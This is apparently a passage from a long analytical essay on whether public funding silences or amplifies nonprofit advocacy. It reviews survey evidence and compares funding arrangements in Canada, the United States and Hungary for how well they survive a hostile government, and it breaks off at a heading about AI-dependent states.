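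Officials rarely punish a group openly, but a threat can be enough to put pressure on it. In 2003 Andrew Natsios, head of the American foreign aid agency, told aid groups in Iraq that they were "arms of the U.S. government" and threatened to replace those that did not support American policy. Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire cite this as an example of pressure from a funder in *Does government funding depoliticize nongovernmental organizations?* (2017).

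Groups also misread the ban on lobbying with grant money. In a 2000 survey that Chaves and colleagues cite, 68 percent of nonprofit executives wrongly believed that their organizations could not lobby at all if they took any government funding. One organization for children with intellectual disabilities, which received more than $4 million from its state, split in two so that one half could campaign against the state's budget cuts while the other held the contracts.

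A grant can reduce advocacy even when nobody is afraid to speak out. In Cuyahoga County, Ohio, nonprofits with growing public funding shifted staff time from services and advocacy to writing applications and documenting needs.

The amplification hypothesis is that public money makes a group advocate more. The money can pay for an employee who reads draft laws, and running a public program brings that employee into regular contact with officials. The group also has an income to defend. In San Francisco, nonprofits packed a legislative chamber with hundreds of elderly or disabled clients to press for more money. Such a group is fairly safe from punishment if the city has nobody else to run the service. In New York State, agencies and nonprofits told a researcher that they depended on each other to an almost identical degree.

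Both hypotheses can be true of the same organization. Because of her government contract, a shelter director may go to city hall more often but choose her words more carefully there. A survey that counts her visits will measure only the first effect.

### What the surveys found

Chaves and colleagues tested the hypotheses on two sets of American organizations whose main purpose was not political. The first was a national sample of 1,236 religious congregations, surveyed in 1998 about eight activities, from distributing voter guides to organizing demonstrations. About 3 percent of the congregations received public money for social services. Of these, 59 percent had done at least one of the eight activities, compared with 41 percent of the others.

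A large, outward-looking church is more likely both to run a publicly funded food bank and to invite a politician to speak. The researchers therefore adjusted for size, race, theology, education and general involvement in the community. Funded congregations were still more likely to do each of the eight things, although chance could easily explain four of the differences. The largest difference was in taking part in demonstrations and marches, where the odds were about 3.5 times as high. If 9 percent of unfunded congregations take part, about 26 percent of otherwise similar funded ones would.

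The second set was nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul. Researchers interviewed their managers in 1980 and four more times, ending in 1994. For each period, they checked whether organizations that had public money at the start were more or less likely to go on to lobby than those that did not.

| Period | Lobbied, with public money at the start | Lobbied, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980–1984 | 35% | 13% |
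| 1984–1988 | 33% | 16% |
| 1988–1992 | 25% | 20% |
| 1992–1994 | 40% | 17% |

Chaves and colleagues made twelve estimates of the effect of public money on lobbying, using three measures of funding in each of four periods and adjusting for other differences. Three estimates showed that public money increased lobbying, and nine showed no clear effect. The researchers concluded that government funding does not suppress political activity.

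The nine unclear results are weaker evidence than they may seem. For 1988–1992, the best estimate is that public money cut the odds of lobbying by about a third, but the margin of error runs from a cut of more than three-quarters to a doubling. With only about 160 organizations left, the study could have missed a large silencing effect in that period. It is less likely to have missed one in all four periods, and the findings on congregations also count against a large effect.

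The American evidence that public money silences nonprofits is thinner than a list of citations suggests. Leech (2006) titled an American study of the two hypotheses *Funding Faction or Buying Silence?* Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire cite that study and a 2003 book by Jeffrey Berry and David Arons as evidence that less political nonprofits seek more federal money and that those with more federal money lobby less. But Chaves and colleagues cite Berry's survey as finding no relationship between the government's share of a nonprofit's budget and how much the nonprofit lobbied.

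Neumayr, Schneider and Meyer surveyed Austrian nonprofits for *Public Funding and Its Impact on Nonprofit Advocacy* (2015) and found that those relying heavily on public money were no less active in advocacy than the rest. Austrian governments have long consulted established associations, which may make criticism feel less risky there.

Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire found more cause for worry in a study of 1,105 NGOs in the EU's Transparency Register, which asks each group to estimate what it spends on influencing EU institutions. About two-thirds of the groups reported spending something, whether or not they received public money. But among groups with similar budgets, fields and home-country regulations, those with public funding were about 7 percentage points less likely to report spending anything on lobbying.

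In Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire's main estimate, the predicted share of a group's budget spent on lobbying is 36.4 percent if the group takes no public money and 26.7 percent if all its money is public. For money from national governments alone, the predicted share falls from 35 to 23.3 percent. EU money had no clear effect. Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire attribute the difference to the EU's need for expertise and legitimacy, which they say makes it more tolerant of pressure than national governments are.

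A simpler explanation is that the register counts only lobbying aimed at the EU, and a Spanish group with a grant from Madrid may spend its lobbying budget in Madrid. That group would appear to lobby less than one funded by Brussels even if it lobbied just as much. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because national money was still associated with less lobbying among groups with a base in Belgium.

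The study also compares a publicly funded group with a privately funded group of the same size, but a group that wins a grant usually grows. Suppose a group has a budget of €1 million, including €200,000 of public money, and wins a grant of another €200,000. On Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire's estimates, doubling its public money goes with about 6 percent less spending on lobbying, but a budget 20 percent larger goes with about 9 percent more. Overall, the group would spend about 2 percent more. It would spend 6 percent less only if the grant replaced private donations. The same figures can therefore support either hypothesis, depending on whether public money adds to a group's other income or replaces it.

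*Taming Through Support?* supports the silence hypothesis with a larger sample, about 4,500 youth organizations in nine European countries. The researchers looked for signs of political activity on the organizations' websites and found less of it among those with public funding. But websites may leave out some political activity, such as private meetings with ministers. Public money for young people also often goes to sports and leisure groups, which may be politically inactive because they never wanted to campaign, not because funding silenced them.

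*Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* (2026) used surveys of national voluntary organizations in Norway from 1983 and 2013, with 1,120 and 933 replies, to examine which ones had regular contact with parliament, the cabinet or the ministries. Organizations with more public money were more likely to have such contact, and the link was stronger in 2013. Those that got a larger share of their budget from the state were also more likely to have it, by about the same margin in both years. These findings are only partial evidence against Toje's fear, because public money made little or no difference to how often organizations with contact had it, and some of the contact with ministries probably concerned the grants themselves.

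The broadest estimate comes from *Fear the Government?* (Lu 2018), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 218 estimates from 38 studies. It found a slight positive association between government funding and advocacy. Lu called government money a possible "weak catalyst" for taking part in policy.

| Study | Groups | Measure of advocacy | Association with public money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
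| Chaves and colleagues | 1,236 U.S. congregations | Eight political activities | Positive; clear for four of the eight |
| Chaves and colleagues | 229 Minnesota nonprofits, falling to 156 | Any lobbying in the period | Positive in three of twelve estimates, otherwise unclear |
| Neumayr and colleagues | Austrian nonprofits | Engagement in advocacy | No reduction |
| Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire | 1,105 NGOs in the EU register | Spending on EU lobbying | Negative for national money, unclear for EU money |
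| Lu | 38 earlier studies | Various | Slightly positive |
| *Taming Through Support?* | About 4,500 European youth organizations | Political activity shown on websites | Negative |
| *Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* | National organizations in Norway | Regular contact with central government | Positive for having contact, little or none for its frequency |

Some earlier researchers had suggested that groups fall silent only when government provides more than half of their income. Neither Chaves and colleagues nor Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire found such a threshold. The data on congregations could hardly have shown one, since only seven congregations got more than a tenth of their income from government.

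### Why the correlations can mislead

Energetic organizations apply for more grants and also lobby more, so comparing funded groups with unfunded ones can hide a silencing effect. Suppose a country has 100 energetic groups and 100 quiet ones, and grants go to 60 of the energetic groups and 20 of the quiet ones. Without a grant, 60 percent of energetic groups and 10 percent of quiet groups lobby. A grant makes both kinds more cautious, so the shares fall to 50 and 5 percent among groups that receive one. Overall, about 39 percent of funded groups still lobby, compared with 27 percent of unfunded groups.

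| Invented example | Energetic groups that lobby | Quiet groups that lobby | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a grant | 30 of 60 | 1 of 20 | 31 of 80 (39%) |
| Without a grant | 24 of 40 | 8 of 80 | 32 of 120 (27%) |

In the example, a survey would find that funded groups lobby much more than unfunded ones, even though every grant made its recipient less likely to lobby. European data probably have the same problem, because richer and more experienced groups tend to win EU grants.

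The opposite bias can make funded groups look silenced when the money has not changed their behavior. A ministry may prefer to fund groups that already agree with it and so have less to complain about. Many grants also pay for services, so they attract organizations that never had much interest in politics.

Surveys of funded groups miss the harshest cases, in which a group criticizes its funder, loses its grant and shuts down. The antipoverty office stopped paying the Syracuse organizers directly within a year, so a 1967 survey of its grantees would not have included them. Other groups in the city might still have drawn a lesson from what happened.

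Bloodgood and Tremblay-Boire tested whether outspoken groups avoid government money. If so, they reasoned, a group's field should matter more than its funding, because environmental groups are said to guard their independence. They reported that environmental groups, which they identified by an interest in energy, spent only about 0.9 percent more of their budgets on lobbying. But the coefficient in their results is 0.0888, which means 8.9 percentage points on the scale they use for funding. That is almost as large as the 9.7-point gap between groups with no public money and groups funded entirely by it. The 0.9 percent appears to be a mistake, and correcting it makes their case against self-selection much weaker. A group's field is also a poor measure of how outspoken it is, since the test treats outspoken and timid environmental groups alike.

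The Minnesota study deals best with these problems. Chaves and colleagues measured funding first and lobbying afterwards, and in three of the four periods they adjusted for whether the organization had already been lobbying, which removes much of the advantage that energetic groups have. They also tested whether lobbying led to later funding. It clearly did in 5 of 24 tests and had the opposite effect in one, so some reverse causation is possible but unlikely to explain everything.

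Even this study could not follow organizations that disappeared. Nearly a third of the original 229 had dropped out by 1994, and small and new ones were the most likely to do so. It is also possible that an organization already planning to expand sought a grant and hired a lobbyist around the same time, without one causing the other.

Lu's meta-analysis covers more studies, but if most of them compare energetic grantees with quieter groups, their average will contain the same error.

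A competition that funds groups in ranked order, as LIFE does, would allow a better test. The last group to get money and the first to miss it are probably much alike. A researcher who followed such pairs for several years, including any group that closed, could learn a good deal about what the money itself does. Each LIFE round funds few groups, so the researcher would need many rounds or programs.

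### What a count of activity misses

Public money may change what a group lobbies for, even if the group lobbies as often as before. For *Keeping the Lights On* (2012), Jennifer Mosley interviewed managers of nonprofit homeless services in Chicago. Worry about government funding led them to advocate, as the amplification hypothesis predicts. But they mostly wanted to protect their funding and promote their organizations to the officials who controlled it. They put less effort into changing policy or representing homeless people.

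Suppose a shelter used to meet with officials four times a year about rents and evictions, and now meets with them six times a year about the nightly rate the city pays for each bed. A survey that counts meetings would record 50 percent more lobbying, even though the shelter no longer says anything about why its residents lost their homes.

Chaves and colleagues admit that they could not tell self-interested lobbying from the public-spirited kind, but say the two are often hard to separate because a higher budget for a homeless shelter also means more beds. That is true, but a harder test is whether the shelter also asks for things that would help its clients and not itself. Rent vouchers, for example, would let some residents move out and leave the shelter with empty beds that it would have to justify to the city.

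Public money can also change a group's tactics. *Advocacy on a Tightrope* (Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that nonprofits more dependent on public funding prefer cooperation with officials to confrontation. Its own research covers Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. *Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* summarizes that research as showing that heavily funded nonprofits there focus on cooperative contacts related to the services they deliver and do less to shape new policy.

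The Norwegian results depend on whether an organization had a seat on a state council, board or committee. In 2013, among organizations without a seat, those with more public money directed more of their contact toward parliament and the cabinet, where politicians make policy. Among organizations with a seat, those with more public money directed slightly more of their contact toward the ministries that carry policy out. Public money may therefore have helped organizations without a seat enter the policy debate, while drawing those with a seat further into administration. The surveys questioned organizations at two points thirty years apart and did not follow the same ones throughout, so they cannot establish that the money caused either difference.

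A group that can telephone the official drafting a rule may achieve more than one that protests outside her office. But a group with this kind of access may drop demands that would end the relationship, and its members may never learn which ones.

The tone of a group's advocacy is harder to measure than its tactics, because a survey question about whether the group lobbied would not detect whether it held back criticism. The Norwegian study cites research on Sweden that describes a "culture of advocacy", in which people understand public funding to include a right to criticize the government. The same research found that funding may still discourage more overt criticism.

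The congregations are an exception. Funded congregations exceeded the others most in their use of demonstrations, which they should have avoided if public money generally silenced its recipients. They could risk protesting because nearly all of them would have survived the loss of their grants.

The type of grant probably matters too. The Norwegian study cites American research in which general operating grants tended to encourage advocacy, while narrowly defined service contracts had no effect or reduced it. This is plausible because an operating grant can pay for a policy officer, while a contract for hot meals usually cannot. Selection may also explain some of the difference, since governments probably give general support to groups already involved in policy.

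An organization's history can show changes that a survey would miss. In *The Visible Hand of the State* (2014), Bert Fraussen traced the development of a Belgian environmental organization that relied on public funding. He found that its dependence on the state affected its mission, structure and strategy differently. An environmental group might, for example, hire accountants and project managers to satisfy a ministry, and stop blocking roads, but still want to close the same power stations. The term "co-opted" would fit such a group's structure and perhaps its tactics, but not its aims. Because Fraussen studied only one organization, his findings can't establish how common this is.

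### Which effects are well supported

The best-supported finding is that ordinary levels of public funding do not stop American service nonprofits and congregations from taking part in politics. It is less certain that funding makes them more active, because much of the difference between funded and unfunded groups could come from energetic groups being the ones that seek grants.

There is also fairly good evidence that service providers who depend on government contracts favor cooperation with officials and spend much of their effort on their own funding. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and one-time surveys, but the findings from Chicago and Flanders agree, even though nonprofits in the two places work under very different systems.

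The European evidence does not clearly support either hypothesis. The Austrian and Norwegian studies, from countries where governments routinely consult associations, did not find that funding generally silences groups. The studies of the EU register and of youth organizations found that funded groups were less active, but neither can rule out that those groups were less active to begin with. The claim that national money silences groups while EU money does not is plausible but unproven.

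The evidence is thinnest for organizations that exist mainly to advocate and live on operating grants, such as the environmental networks in Brussels. Chaves and colleagues guessed that public money would not quiet these groups either, but left them out of their study. Such groups have strong convictions and often little other income, so both hypotheses apply especially strongly to them.

Nearly all the research also comes from democracies at times when governments seldom ended a grant to punish a critic. A group that speaks freely because it has never seen a grant ended this way may become cautious after the first case.

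## Funding arrangements and how well they survive a hostile government

A funded group that wants to criticize its government needs to know who could stop its money, how quickly, and how much trouble it would cause them. A minister who dislikes a group can often let its grant run out, whereas a president has to persuade Congress to close a corporation it created. Some American farm levies have continued for decades without an annual vote.

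### Canada's grants to women's groups

Canada's federal government has funded women's groups through its Women's Program since 1973. According to Status of Women Canada, the agency that later ran it, the program followed a royal commission's recommendation and supported groups that sought equality for women in law, politics and the economy. Ministers set the conditions, so no group had a right to a grant.

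The best-known recipient was the National Action Committee on the Status of Women, a coalition that got 90 percent of its funding from government, according to its entry in *The Canadian Encyclopedia*. In a 1991 information sheet, the committee complained that the Conservative government had cut the program by $2 million in 1989–90 and another $1.6 million the next year, leaving $9.4 million. *Women Occupy Secretary of State Office* (Reimer, 1990) describes how about a hundred women in Newfoundland occupied a federal office for five days in March 1990. Sit-ins followed across the country, and the government eventually announced more money. But the decline continued, and by 1998 the budget for women's organizations had fallen from $13 million to $8 million.

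The Canadian Encyclopedia attributes the cuts in the National Action Committee's funding to the committee's opposition to the Charlottetown Accord, a set of constitutional changes that voters rejected in 1992. This may be true, but deficits probably explain more of the program's overall decline than revenge does. The program's budget began to shrink three years before the Accord, and the Liberals continued the cuts after 1993, when they were reducing spending throughout the government.

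The government also shifted from core funding, the Canadian term for operating grants, to project grants. Many groups told the House of Commons Standing Committee on the Status of Women that this had made it harder for them to mobilize, according to the committee's *Funding Through the Women's Program*. The National Action Committee closed most of its regional offices and suspended its activities in the early 2000s with a debt of only $100,000.

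Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who took office in Canada in 2006, restricted what the Women's Program could fund but increased its budget. *The Impacts of Funding and Program Changes at Status of Women Canada*, by the House of Commons Standing Committee on the Status of Women, describes the funding conditions introduced that September. They dropped the goals of equality and of involving women's organizations in making public policy, allowed for-profit organizations to apply, and excluded advocacy and lobbying directed at any level of Canadian government. Status of Women Canada also closed 12 of its 16 regional offices, and the minister moved the $5 million saved into grants. The 2007 budget raised the program's permanent funding from $10 million to $19 million a year, according to Women and Gender Equality Canada's *Women's Program Evaluation*.

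The minister, Bev Oda, wanted to pay for direct help such as job training and mentoring. One witness told the committee that more front-line groups could now apply. But the larger budget did not help a group like Jennifer deGroot's in Manitoba, which involved women in policy debates. She said its work no longer fitted the program at all.

The ban lasted almost ten years. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government made advocacy eligible again from July 1, 2016, according to a news release from Status of Women Canada (2016). The Liberals also added large sums, but mostly for fixed periods. *Gender equality funding in Canada*, published by the left-leaning Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, reported that by the summer of 2025 the department faced an 80 percent fall in funding by 2027–28. The Women's Program would have dropped to $18.9 million, close to the permanent amount set in 2007. No minister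 would have had to announce a cut, because the temporary money would have run out.

Women's groups campaigned across the country, and on October 29, 2025, Mark Carney's Liberal government announced new funding. The Government of Canada's *Supporting the Department for Women and Gender Equality* (2025) puts the Women's Program's share at $382.5 million over five years and $76.5 million a year after that. The November 2026 budget also includes money for the program from 2027–28, according to Juno News' *BUDGET*, a hostile account from a partisan outlet.

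The program still pays only for time-limited projects. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites Lindsay Tedds's complaint that the government expects groups to thank it for reversing the cuts. If groups say the money is not enough, people call them impossible to please.

### Paying for lawsuits against the government

Canada's federal government funds the Court Challenges Program, which pays for lawsuits against governments, including the federal government. The program began in 1978 with cases about language rights and expanded to human rights after Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982. Canadian Heritage's *Evaluation of the Court Challenges Program 2017-18 to 2022-23* (2024) estimates that the program has funded at least 1,600 applications. These include one for the 1990 Supreme Court case that gave French- and English-speaking minorities the right to manage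 their own schools.

Canada's Conservative government ended the Court Challenges Program in 1992. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *‘Court Challenges Program’ a political football that’s back in play* (2016), the Liberals revived it in 1994 as an independent nonprofit, and the Conservatives ended it again in 2006 on the grounds that it was poor value for money. The nonprofit's independence kept ministers from choosing the cases, but it still depended on government money. Existing cases were better protected than the program itself, which was still winding down in 2015.

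After protests and a lawsuit, the Canadian government restored funding for language cases in 2008. Funding for human rights cases did not return until the Liberals revived the full program in 2017. Language minorities were probably better placed to get their money back because more than 400 nongovernmental organizations work on official languages, and the federal government funds many of them. People with human rights claims against the government have less in common and no comparable network.

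The University of Ottawa now runs the program, and two expert panels decide which cases to fund. Ministers appoint the panel members but have no say over individual cases. The panels can normally give up to $200,000 for a human rights trial and $150,000 for a language rights trial. From 2018–19 to 2022–23 they approved 275 of 529 applications.

The revived program funds challenges to federal, provincial and territorial laws in language cases, but only to federal laws in human rights cases. This restriction avoids quarrels with the provinces, but it excludes provincial laws on matters such as family life and social services, which affect most people more directly. Nearly a quarter of the human rights applications failed because they did not challenge a federal law.

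Critics also want more transparency and ideological balance. Nelson Voice's *Report calls for transparency and ideological balance in federally funded legal battles* describes a report that found that eight of 26 human rights cases (31 percent) sought more government money or services. That is a small number, and it means little unless we know which applications the panels rejected. But the program's confidentiality rules make the charge of imbalance hard to check, and the government's own evaluators recommended better reporting on funded cases.

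A federal briefing from April 2026, in the Government of Canada's *Other Items of Interest*, puts the Court Challenges Program's budget at $10.4 million and claims that the program now has "legislative protection" because two laws mention it. Nelson Voice reports that a bill to make the program permanent died in 2025. Both can be right if the present laws allow a minister to fund the program and the bill would have required it. In that case, a hostile government could cancel it again, as the Conservatives did in 2006. Ian Brodie, who was Harper's chief of staff at the time, later told a parliamentary committee that the program had gone through a cycle of creation and cancellation, according to openparliament.ca.

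### American grants since 2025

On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum telling federal agencies to review all their funding of nongovernmental organizations and to make future decisions according to his administration's goals. In it, he accused many of these organizations of working against the national interest, but he named none, and the memorandum did not itself end any grants.

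President Trump's executive order of August 7, 2025, requires a senior political appointee at each agency to review new discretionary grants, which must advance the president's policy priorities where applicable. Expert reviewers can still give advice, but the appointee does not have to follow it. The order also told agencies to include grant terms that let them stop paying when a grant no longer serves their priorities or the national interest. It does not cover money that a law distributes by formula, such as most federal funding for older people's services.

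Agencies had already begun ending grants under an existing rule with similar wording. In April 2025 the Justice Department canceled more than 360 grants, originally worth about $800 million. Many had gone to nonprofits that worked to prevent violence or help crime victims. In July a federal judge called the way the department canceled the grants shameful, but ruled that he had no power to reverse the cancellations.

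The Supreme Court made such cases harder to win quickly. In two emergency orders that year, it indicated that disputes over canceled grants generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but usually cannot order an agency to resume a grant. If a nonprofit has enough savings to pay its staff for three months and its case takes two years, it may close before it wins the money.

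The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, found that about a third of the nonprofits it surveyed had lost government funding, or had it delayed or stopped, in early 2025. The survey cannot isolate the effect of the February memorandum, because the administration had started freezing grants in January. The survey was also too early to measure the effect of the August order, and it covered nonprofits of every kind, most of which do little advocacy. The order's effect on advocacy may be harder to see, because a count of canceled grants would miss groups that remove a sentence from their application or decide not to apply.

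### A corporation to pay for legal services

The federal anti-poverty office also began paying lawyers for poor people in 1965. Its director, Sargent Shriver, reserved money in Washington for the lawyers because few community action agencies chose to fund people who might oppose them. The American Bar Association, the main national lawyers' group, supported the plan on condition that the profession help oversee it. By 1968 there were 260 programs, in every state except North Dakota, whose governor had vetoed the grants. Legal Aid History's *1965-1975* cites a study that found the lawyers won 62 percent of 119 Supreme Court cases they brought between 1966 and 1974.

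These victories changed welfare rules for millions of people. In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), the Court struck down state rules that made new residents wait a year for welfare. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required officials to offer a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments. The program's managers had made such "law reform" its chief goal in 1967 because they could never pay enough lawyers to help every poor client individually.

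In January 1973, President Nixon chose Howard Phillips, an opponent of the legal services program, to run the anti-poverty office. "I think legal services is rotten and it will be destroyed," Phillips said, according to Legal Aid History. He dropped law reform as a goal and put the local programs on month-to-month funding, so they could not safely hire a lawyer for a case that might take a year. A federal court stopped him, but only because Nixon had not submitted his name to the Senate for confirmation, so a properly appointed director might have succeeded.

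In July 1974 Congress created the Legal Services Corporation to take over the program. The corporation is a private nonprofit with an 11-member board, which the president appoints and the Senate confirms. No more than six members may belong to the same party. The corporation pays independent local organizations to litigate for clients and does not do so itself.

In return for their support, Nixon's conservative allies wanted to close the national "back-up centers", which helped local lawyers with research and major cases. Representative Edith Green, whose earlier amendment had given local governments more control over community action, wrote a provision meant to close them. But she misunderstood how the centers worked and barred grants for research and training without barring grants to represent clients. Many centers also represented clients, so they kept receiving money from the corporation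 until 1996.

President Reagan proposed closing the Legal Services Corporation in 1981. Congress kept it but cut its budget by a quarter, from $321 million to $241 million. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, some of their leaders planned to phase it out over three years. The law passed in 1996 instead cut the corporation's budget from $400 million to $278 million and restricted what its lawyers could do.

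| Activity | What happened after 1996 |
| --- | --- |
| Individual cases about housing, benefits or family violence | Continued |
| Class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people | Congress banned them |
| Lobbying legislators and officials | Congress banned most of it, but lawyers could answer an official's written request with other money |
| Challenging welfare laws | Congress banned it; in 2001 the Supreme Court allowed it in individual benefit cases |
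| Lawsuits for prisoners and cases for many immigrants | Congress banned them |
| National back-up centers | They lost the corporation's funding |

Most of the bans applied to everything a recipient did, including work that private donors paid for. Representative Istook and his allies had wanted similar restrictions on federal grantees in general, and Congress imposed these on the lawyers for the poor.

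The loss of class actions mattered a great deal. If a housing authority overcharged 3,000 tenants, one class action could get money back for all of them. Separate cases taking ten hours each would require 30,000 hours, or about 17 lawyers working for a year. A victory for one tenant might persuade the authority to repay the others, but would not require it to.

In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down part of the restrictions, 5–4. Congress had let a lawyer help someone claim welfare benefits but not argue that the welfare law was invalid. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a lawyer speaks for the client, not the government, and that the rule kept courts from hearing arguments they needed to decide a case properly. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that Congress had merely declined to pay for certain lawsuits. The decision left the bans on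 class actions and lobbying in place.

An individual case can still change the law. Atlanta Legal Aid, which the corporation funded, sued Georgia on behalf of a woman with mental disabilities whom the state kept in a hospital although its own doctors thought she could live elsewhere. A second woman joined the case. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the Supreme Court held that unjustified segregation of this kind is discrimination, and disabled people across the country have relied on the decision since.

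The Legal Services Corporation received $560 million for 2025, about half its 1981 budget after adjusting for inflation. The Trump administration proposed closing it, but Congress continued to fund it for 2026. Bar associations have defended it throughout, and every member of Congress represents people who use its local offices.

### Advocates that may sue their own states

Federal law requires every state to have a protection and advocacy agency for people with disabilities. Congress created this system in 1975, after reporters exposed filthy, overcrowded conditions at Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The state ran Willowbrook, so Congress had reason not to rely on states to police their own institutions.

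States were already receiving federal money, divided by formula, to plan services for people with developmental disabilities. To keep this grant, which was larger than the advocacy funding, a state had to set up an advocacy agency that could take legal action and was independent of service providers. A governor who wanted to avoid lawsuits could refuse, but would then have to explain to disabled people and their families why the state had given up the grant.

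The agencies can also visit institutions and, under certain conditions, read residents' records. A governor chooses which organization fills the role but cannot later replace it without good cause. Most states chose a private nonprofit. Virginia used a state agency, which sued state officials in federal court for records about deaths and injuries in state institutions. Virginia argued that one part of a state could not sue another in federal court, but the Supreme Court let the case proceed in *Virginia Office for Protection and Advocacy v. Stewart* (2011).

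Congress later added people with mental illness and other groups. There are now 57 agencies, including those in the territories and one for Native Americans. In fiscal 2024 the two largest programs, for developmental disabilities and mental illness, received about $45 million and $40 million, an average of roughly $1.5 million per agency, though agencies in large states get more. Congress kept the main programs going in 2026 while the administration sought cuts to disability services.

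The larger grant protects these agencies from the states but not from Congress, which could remove the condition or stop funding the agencies. A state can also make the agencies less effective without cutting their funding, for example by denying them access to records so that their lawyers must spend scarce time obtaining it.

Congress bars legal services organizations from bringing class actions, but it has not barred these agencies, which have used class actions to challenge whole institutions. This makes them unusually free for publicly funded advocates. But an agency with $1.5 million cannot bring many cases against a state with hundreds of government lawyers, so it has to choose its cases carefully.

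### A levy on cattle

The beef checkoff is a compulsory payment of $1 each time someone in the United States sells a head of cattle, and importers pay an equivalent amount. Congress authorized it in 1985, collection began the next year, and about 79 percent of the producers who voted in a 1988 referendum chose to keep it.

State beef councils collect the checkoff money. They can keep up to half and send the rest to a national board, whose members the Secretary of Agriculture appoints from industry nominees. A committee drawn from the board and the state councils hires industry organizations to run advertising, research and consumer education. By law, these organizations may not use the money to influence government policy, except to recommend changes to the checkoff.

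Most of the national board's contract money goes to the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, which also lobbies Congress for cattle producers. The association pays for lobbying from members' dues and other private income. But the checkoff supplies most of its revenue and helps pay for shared costs such as offices and accounting, so the association is much larger than its dues could support. A 2010 review found that the association had charged the checkoff for some costs it should have covered with its own money, and the association returned more than $200,000.

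Ranchers must pay the levy even if they disagree with the association. Many small ranchers wanted a law requiring shops to label beef with its country of origin, but the association opposed it. A rancher who supported the law and sold 400 cattle a year still had to pay $400, some of which helped sustain the association.

Opponents challenged the checkoff in court and lost. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that the checkoff's advertising was the government's own speech, because Congress had set the message and the Secretary of Agriculture supervised it. The decision made the levy safer, since ranchers had no more right to refuse payment than taxpayers who dislike a government campaign.

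A hostile government would find the checkoff hard to stop. Congress does not have to approve the money each year, and producers can end the levy only if enough of them request a referendum and a majority then votes to end it. Bills to bar contracts with groups that lobby have not passed. But the rate has always been $1, which now buys about a third of what it did in 1985.

This arrangement works only where there is a sale to tax. Tenants could perhaps pay through their rent, but a levy on homeless people or nursing home residents would make no sense.

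### Letting residents assign the money

In 1992, in the same debate as Cohen and Rogers, the political scientist Philippe Schmitter proposed a system in which residents rather than officials choose which associations get public money. Everyone would contribute through the tax system and receive a voucher of equal value to assign to one or more associations. To receive vouchers, an association would have to accept public rules, such as keeping open accounts and choosing its leaders democratically.

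Suppose a country gives each of its 10 million residents a $20 voucher, at a maximum cost of $200 million. If 4.5 million people use theirs, associations receive $90 million.

| Invented association | People who choose it | Income from vouchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer charity | 900,000 | $18 million |
| Tenants' union | 60,000 | $1.2 million |
| Landlords' association | 15,000 | $300,000 |
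| Prisoners' rights group | 5,000 | $100,000 |

A housing minister who dislikes the tenants' union cannot cut its $1.2 million without changing the rules for everyone. If 10,000 tenants decide that the union has become too friendly with the minister and stop assigning it their $20, it loses $200,000. Supporters give up none of their own money, which removes the free-rider problem. Unlike with donations, rich and poor people have the same amount to assign.

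But in a small country, the prisoners' group would remain poor even if every prisoner supported it. The system rewards causes with many supporters, and some people need advocacy because they are few or unpopular. Others, such as people with advanced dementia, could not choose a group to support.

Well-known organizations would also have an advantage. A voter has little reason to study rival tenants' unions before assigning $20, and will probably pick a familiar name. Associations might then spend much of their income on advertising. If the tenants' union spent $8 to win each voucher, it would have $720,000 left for its work. The government would also have to keep people's choices secret, or a tenant might hesitate to name a group that it considers an enemy.

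Hungary has tested part of Schmitter's plan. Since 1997, its taxpayers have been able to assign 1 percent of their income tax to an eligible nonprofit. Unlike in Schmitter's plan, people who pay more tax control more money. Animal shelters and charities for sick children have been among the most popular choices, while advocacy groups have received much less.

The Hungarian system also showed how a hostile government could get around taxpayers' choices by restricting which groups they were allowed to choose. In 2025 Viktor Orbán's party introduced a bill that would have let the government list foreign-funded organizations as threats to national sovereignty. Listed groups would have lost their right to receive the 1 percent. The party postponed the vote after large protests.

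### What durable arrangements have in common

| Arrangement | Who can stop the money | How fast | Political cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian women's grants | Ministers | At the next round, or when temporary money expires | Protests, but little cost if only the conditions change |
| Court Challenges Program | The federal cabinet | At once for new cases | Protests and lawsuits, mainly from language minorities |
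| U.S. discretionary grants | Agency heads | Within days | Lawsuits that may come too late for the group |
| Legal Services Corporation | Congress | At the next budget | A fight with bar associations and members whose districts have offices |
| Protection and advocacy agencies | Congress; a state only by giving up a larger grant | At the next budget | Opposition from disabled people and their families |
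| Beef checkoff | Producers in a referendum, or Congress | Probably years | A fight with the main cattle lobby |
| Hungary's 1 percent | Each taxpayer; parliament by changing who is eligible | Yearly for taxpayers; once a new law takes effect for parliament | Anger from taxpayers who lose a choice |

The American arrangements that lasted longest were those that the executive branch could not end alone and that had more influential defenders than the people they served. Poor tenants could not have saved the Legal Services Corporation in 1981 or 1995 without the bar associations. The cattlemen's association has an even stronger reason to defend the beef checkoff, since it receives much of the money the checkoff raises.

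These defenders mostly saved the institutions but not the activities that had made them enemies. Legislators who could not close the corporation banned class actions and lobbying but kept the individual cases that few people would publicly oppose. Canada's Conservatives similarly increased the Women's Program's grants but made advocacy ineligible for them. The beef levy never paid for lobbying directly, and the association it supports can lobby only because it has other income.

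The protection and advocacy agencies are the main exception, since they have lasted fifty years and can still sue their states over whole institutions. One reason may be that they seldom sue the members of Congress who fund them. That cannot be the full explanation, because legal services lawyers also sued states and lost the power to bring class actions. Disabled people have relatives in every district and in both parties, and few politicians want to campaign against them. Welfare recipients, prisoners and immigrants have rarely had that political support, so the same legal design might not have left their lawyers as free.

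## Whether states that depend on AI would keep paying

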